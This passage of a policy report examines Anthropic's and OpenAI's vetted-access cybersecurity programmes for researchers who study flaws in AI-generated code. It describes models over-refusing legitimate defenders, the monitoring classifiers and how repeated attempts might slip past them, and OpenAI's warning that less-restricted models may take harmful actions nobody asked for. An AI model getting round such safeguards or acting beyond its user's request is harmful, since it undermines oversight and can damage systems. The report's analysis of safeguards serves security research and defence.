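One proposed solution is to let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers, who would use the model through a key that the company could trace to the organisation. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse. This would keep the company from favouring researchers it likes, but access would again depend on who the researcher is. An independent researcher such as Churilov might have struggled to find a sponsor. The other solution is a suspension followed by an appeal, with published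 criteria and preferably an independent reviewer. Researchers would be judged by their conduct, but they may be locked out for weeks while they wait.

How cautious a company should be depends on what a researcher requests. If Anna asks only for the code for ordinary online shops and blogs, suspending her doesn't improve security, because an attacker can get the same programs from another account or an open-weight model. The company could safely promise not to suspend such accounts. If she asks for working attacks on the programs, the company has more reason to find out who she is, and some companies now check researchers' identity and work before allowing such requests.

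## Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both stop their models from helping with some kinds of hacking, but relax these restrictions for people whose identity and work they have checked. This vetted access affects whether someone like Anna can have a model attack the programs it has written for her.

The restrictions have two layers, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. Training teaches the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor its use for suspicious activity. Neither layer can determine for certain what a user intends. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it.

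The restrictions therefore affect defenders too. By August 2026, many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into Anthropic's new blocks in April. Helton writes about red-team work, in which security professionals test an organisation's defences by attacking it with its permission.

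### Anthropic's three tiers

Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. It now has three, which all cover recent models from the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos families. Anthropic considers Mythos the most capable family at hacking. The table summarises the conditions in the guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
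|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of a record in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
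| Most users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. For the higher tiers, it must attest to further measures, including background checks. Anthropic can enforce the rules on keys through its own software, but for background checks it seems to rely largely on the organisation's attestation.

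Individuals cannot go beyond Defense Access, however experienced they are. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes that tier as open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but the guide does not list such a record as a requirement. It is therefore unclear whether a student who studies generated code but has never reported a bug would qualify.

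The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team needs proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and evidence of its skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests in advance. An established testing firm can instead offer one item from a short list, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE. A CVE credit is weaker evidence than it looks, because flaws invented by AI have also received CVEs. Anthropic warns that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval.

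Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access together with the US government. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most defensive work on a grid fits the lowest tier.

Some activity remains forbidden in all three tiers:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
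- any request with a stated malicious intent

The ban on denial-of-service attacks could affect research on generated code. One flaw that Kordonsky and colleagues reported in their matchmaking site let a visitor stall the server, and the direct way to confirm such a flaw is to stall a server. Stalling a copy on one's own computer harms nobody, but the guide does not mention an exception for it.

Participants also have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this requirement for its most capable models can keep the exemption for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. For everyone else, Anthropic keeps a record that could include unpublished vulnerabilities, and its staff may read exchanges flagged by automatic monitoring.

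### What the test of Claude Opus 5.5 measured

Anthropic tested the new tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times, for a total of 50 trials per configuration.

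Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

The blocks worked on these tasks. The model completed about two thirds of the trials when it wasn't blocked, so Defense Access prevented about 30 completions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. The 67.6% must come from a different number of trials, because no whole number of successes out of 50 gives that figure.

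With four completions in 50 attempts, someone who keeps trying could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would give about a 57% chance of at least one success. The real attempts were probably not independent, since all four completions could have come from one challenge that happened to avoid the classifiers. Repeated blocks should also draw attention to an account, which is one purpose of the monitoring. Neither news report mentions whether the testers tried to disguise their activity, as an attacker would.

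The test also does not measure how often Defense Access interrupts defenders' work. Defense Access does not permit break-in tests, so it is meant to block multistage attacks. Someone who wants to confirm that one login form has no limit on attempts needs to know how often the tier would interrupt that much smaller task. Anthropic tells participants to expect some blocks on permitted work but gives no rate.

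The test also can't show who gets through vetting, because it starts after someone has received access. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic would approve a dishonest applicant or fail to notice a thief using an approved account. Those errors matter most in the Red Team tier, where the safeguards interrupted no trials. That tier still blocks some activities, such as deploying ransomware, but for much other offensive work the only protections are vetting, monitoring and the organisation's own controls. Anthropic could test the vetting by having outsiders submit false applications and publishing how many succeeded.

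### OpenAI's programme from February to August

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity so that their security work was interrupted less often. Those who wanted a more permissive model had to ask to join an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with additional training. The new model refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software, the form in which companies usually distribute programs, without the source code. OpenAI reserved it for the programme's highest tiers, but anyone already in the programme could request access by further proving they were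 defenders. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview on 7 May. On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer layer of safeguards, for most defensive work, including code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for advanced research and for confirming that exploits work.

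OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement produced answers to a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

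Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused nearly all of them. The large increase in compliance came from training a different model. Daybreak Blue may help much more with milder requests, which this evaluation left out. OpenAI made up the requests itself and counted how often the model complied, so the percentages do not show how many of the answers would have worked.

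A more permissive model is also not always more useful to a defender. When OpenAI had its models search a project for vulnerabilities and report them, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Someone who mainly needs to explain flaws so that a project's owner can repair them may do better with Daybreak Blue.

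Approved individuals can use both Daybreak tiers. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and asks them to make legal declarations about their work. From 1 September, individuals also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device needed in addition to the password.

OpenAI also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may take harmful actions its user did not ask for, a risk that remains even when users are vetted. It therefore advises participants to run these models in closed environments, away from the internet and from systems in everyday use.

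### Wide access and narrow release

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI both expected other developers to release models with strong hacking abilities before long, including some that no company could control. The two companies made opposite arguments based on that expectation.

OpenAI concluded that as many legitimate defenders as possible should have such tools first. It wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

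Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April to give a few organisations a head start. It provided a model called Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model generally, because it first had to make progress on safeguards that could block the most dangerous output. In a later update, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built robust enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

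The two companies' approaches differed less in practice than in their announcements. OpenAI also restricted its most permissive model to a vetted group. The companies were releasing different models, and a policy that suits GPT-5.4-Cyber may be reckless for a model that is much better at breaking into systems.

According to CNA, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities found by Anthropic and its partners have so far been rated critical or high. But the partners' figures come from a survey in which fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had patched, ETV Bharat reports. The number patched matters more than the number found, because a head start helps only if the repairs are ready before attackers have similar models. The survey also cannot show what a wider group of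 defenders would have found in the same months.

The better policy depends partly on who can repair the software. When a partner finds a flaw in an operating system, the system's maker can send one update to millions of computers, so giving the model to a few large organisations can protect many people. But generated applications have many separate owners, and a programme for large companies reaches them only indirectly.

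In August, Anthropic began offering the model's cybersecurity capabilities to more people without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A product that uses the model in the background and returns only a finding or a patch gives the user much less control. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can scan their own code this way. The revised programme also accepts applications from businesses that want to build defensive products on these models.

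A company such as Lovable could presumably use that route to check its customers' applications. The customers would get the repairs without having to apply for anything. This suits researchers less well, because they need to write their own prompts and see the model's full answers.

By October, the programmes had become similar. Both give verified individuals some access and reserve their least restricted models or settings for applicants who pass further checks. The main remaining difference for an independent researcher is that only OpenAI considers individuals for its higher tier.

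### How far vetting affects the study of generated code

Neither company requires vetting for ordinary programming. Anna can use a normal account to generate 1,000 shops, blogs and dashboards, then look for recurring flaws with static analysis, which needs no AI model. An attacker can do the same for a few hundred dollars if the study resembles that of Kordonsky and colleagues, or about a thousand if it resembles Churilov's. Vetting cannot limit these measurements to defenders unless the companies also vet everyone who asks for a website.

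The programmes start to matter when a researcher wants help confirming that a flaw is exploitable.

| Step in Anna's study | Access at Anthropic | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Generate ordinary applications | Normal account | Normal account |
| Look for flaws in their code with a model | Normal account | Normal account, or Daybreak Blue if the safeguards interfere |
| Confirm a suspected flaw on her own copy | Defense Access, if the safeguards interfere | Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the test |
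| Develop a new exploit | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |

The border between the last two steps is uncertain. Anthropic puts checking vulnerabilities in Defense Access and developing exploits in Red Team Access, but checking a vulnerability convincingly often requires writing a small exploit. Anna could therefore have permission for the purpose of her work and still have a necessary request blocked.

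If she worked at a university, the university could apply as an organisation, but it would have trouble getting Red Team Access for her. The evidence Anthropic describes is for testing firms, government teams and organisations' own red teams. A university may have a team that attacks its network, but a laboratory that attacks programs it generated for a study doesn't fit any of these categories well. Public research counts as evidence of a team's skill, but only with proof of the organisation's security programme. Anthropic could solve this by adding a category for academic laboratories that attack only programs they made or have permission to test.

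Without vetted access, Anna can still write the exploit herself, use an existing tool or run an open-weight model on her own computer. An attacker can do the same, and many flaws in generated code, such as weak password hashes or Linkable's open database, need no new exploit. Vetting should slow attackers more when an attack requires several difficult steps, as in the CyScenarioBench trials.

Vetted access can also distort a measurement. Ordinary customers use the model with its normal safeguards, so a study of the code they receive should too. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained differently from GPT-5.6 Sol and may write a different sign-up page. Anthropic's programme changes the safeguards on the same model. This is a smaller problem, but the study could then include code from tasks that the classifiers would have blocked for ordinary customers.

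Anna should therefore generate the programs without vetted access and use that access only to test them. At Anthropic, this requires some care, because approval on an individual plan takes effect automatically. She could generate the programs through a separate account with another Anthropic product, since approval for one product does not carry over to another. Using separate accounts would also make her methods easier to describe and repeat.

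### Permission to publish, and money for research

Anthropic's guide does not mention large-scale studies of Claude's own output or whether researchers may publish findings about it. It does allow participants to take part in bug bounties and coordinated disclosure on their own account, so Anthropic expects them to report flaws to others. OpenAI's announcements of February, April and August do not mention these studies either. The April announcement lists "responsible vulnerability research" among the uses it supports, which may or may not include them.

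Researchers approved for either programme must still follow the company's general rules, which can change during a long study. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a revised version of Anthropic's Usage Policy takes effect on 12 November 2026 and refers to the Cyber Verification Program for dual-use research. A researcher should save the version that applied when she generated her programs and, if it is unclear, ask the company about it in writing. The companies could make such requests unnecessary by stating whether people may study generated code at scale, compare it with a competitor's and publish the vulnerability rates.

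Both companies also fund security work, but mostly with other aims. In February, OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It committed another $1 billion in September, including subsidised access and training for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help open-source projects with security.

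One aim of Anthropic's fund is to support approaches that make open-source projects resistant to whole classes of attack, which is closely related to the problem of recurring flaws. A stricter library, like the usual Python one for signed tokens, could qualify. The fund's stated aims do not include measuring how often Claude makes a particular mistake.

Model use for such measurements costs little. One per cent of the $35 million would pay for about 300 tests the size of Churilov's. Researchers may have more trouble paying people to write the scripts, check the scanners' findings and report the flaws, and model credits do not cover salaries. A small fund for that labour would probably achieve more than another large grant of credits.

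### Companies as gatekeepers

Vetted access lets Anthropic and OpenAI influence who can do advanced security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with the model may find flaws that its competitors miss, so a company that is refused access can lose customers. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets both companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous for general sale.

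OpenAI replies that clear criteria and automated checks keep the decisions from being arbitrary. This is reasonable for confirming someone's identity, where a passport is good evidence, but less convincing for deciding whether their research is legitimate, which is partly a matter of judgement. Although OpenAI made the stronger case for objective criteria, Anthropic now gives applicants a fairly detailed list of the evidence it wants, with more detail than OpenAI's August announcement.

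A published list still leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several grounds for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. This caution is reasonable because a government could force a company in its territory to hand over its access. Anthropic may also review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

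Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in April, when it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Anthropic did not create such a body in its October revision. The US government now helps review applicants for the top tier, which is a check on Anthropic's commercial interests, but its involvement is unlikely to reassure foreign organisations and does not help individuals applying for Defense Access.

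The conflict of interest is greatest when a researcher wants to examine the company's own product. If Anna needs Claude's help to prove that code written by Claude is exploitable, Anthropic decides whether she gets it. She has to describe her project in the application, so Anthropic may have a record of her work before she publishes. There is no evidence that either company has refused anyone to avoid embarrassment, but an outsider would have difficulty detecting such a refusal because it could look identical to an honest one.

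Competition limits this power, so one company would struggle to suppress a finding by itself. Anna can use OpenAI's model to attack code that Claude wrote, or vice versa, and an open-weight model requires nobody's approval. But if she uses a rival's model, a company that dislikes the result can point to the competitor's involvement, especially if the competitor also provided free credits. Palmer faced this problem when he reported on Lovable while working for Replit.

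A modest reform would be to have outside reviewers decide only applications to test the company's own models or the code those models write. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar role for independent reviewers in their technical safe harbor. The AI company would still check identities and monitor use, and could still stop an attack in progress. It could also publish how many of these applications the reviewers approved and refused, with the general reasons, without revealing any researcher's unpublished work.
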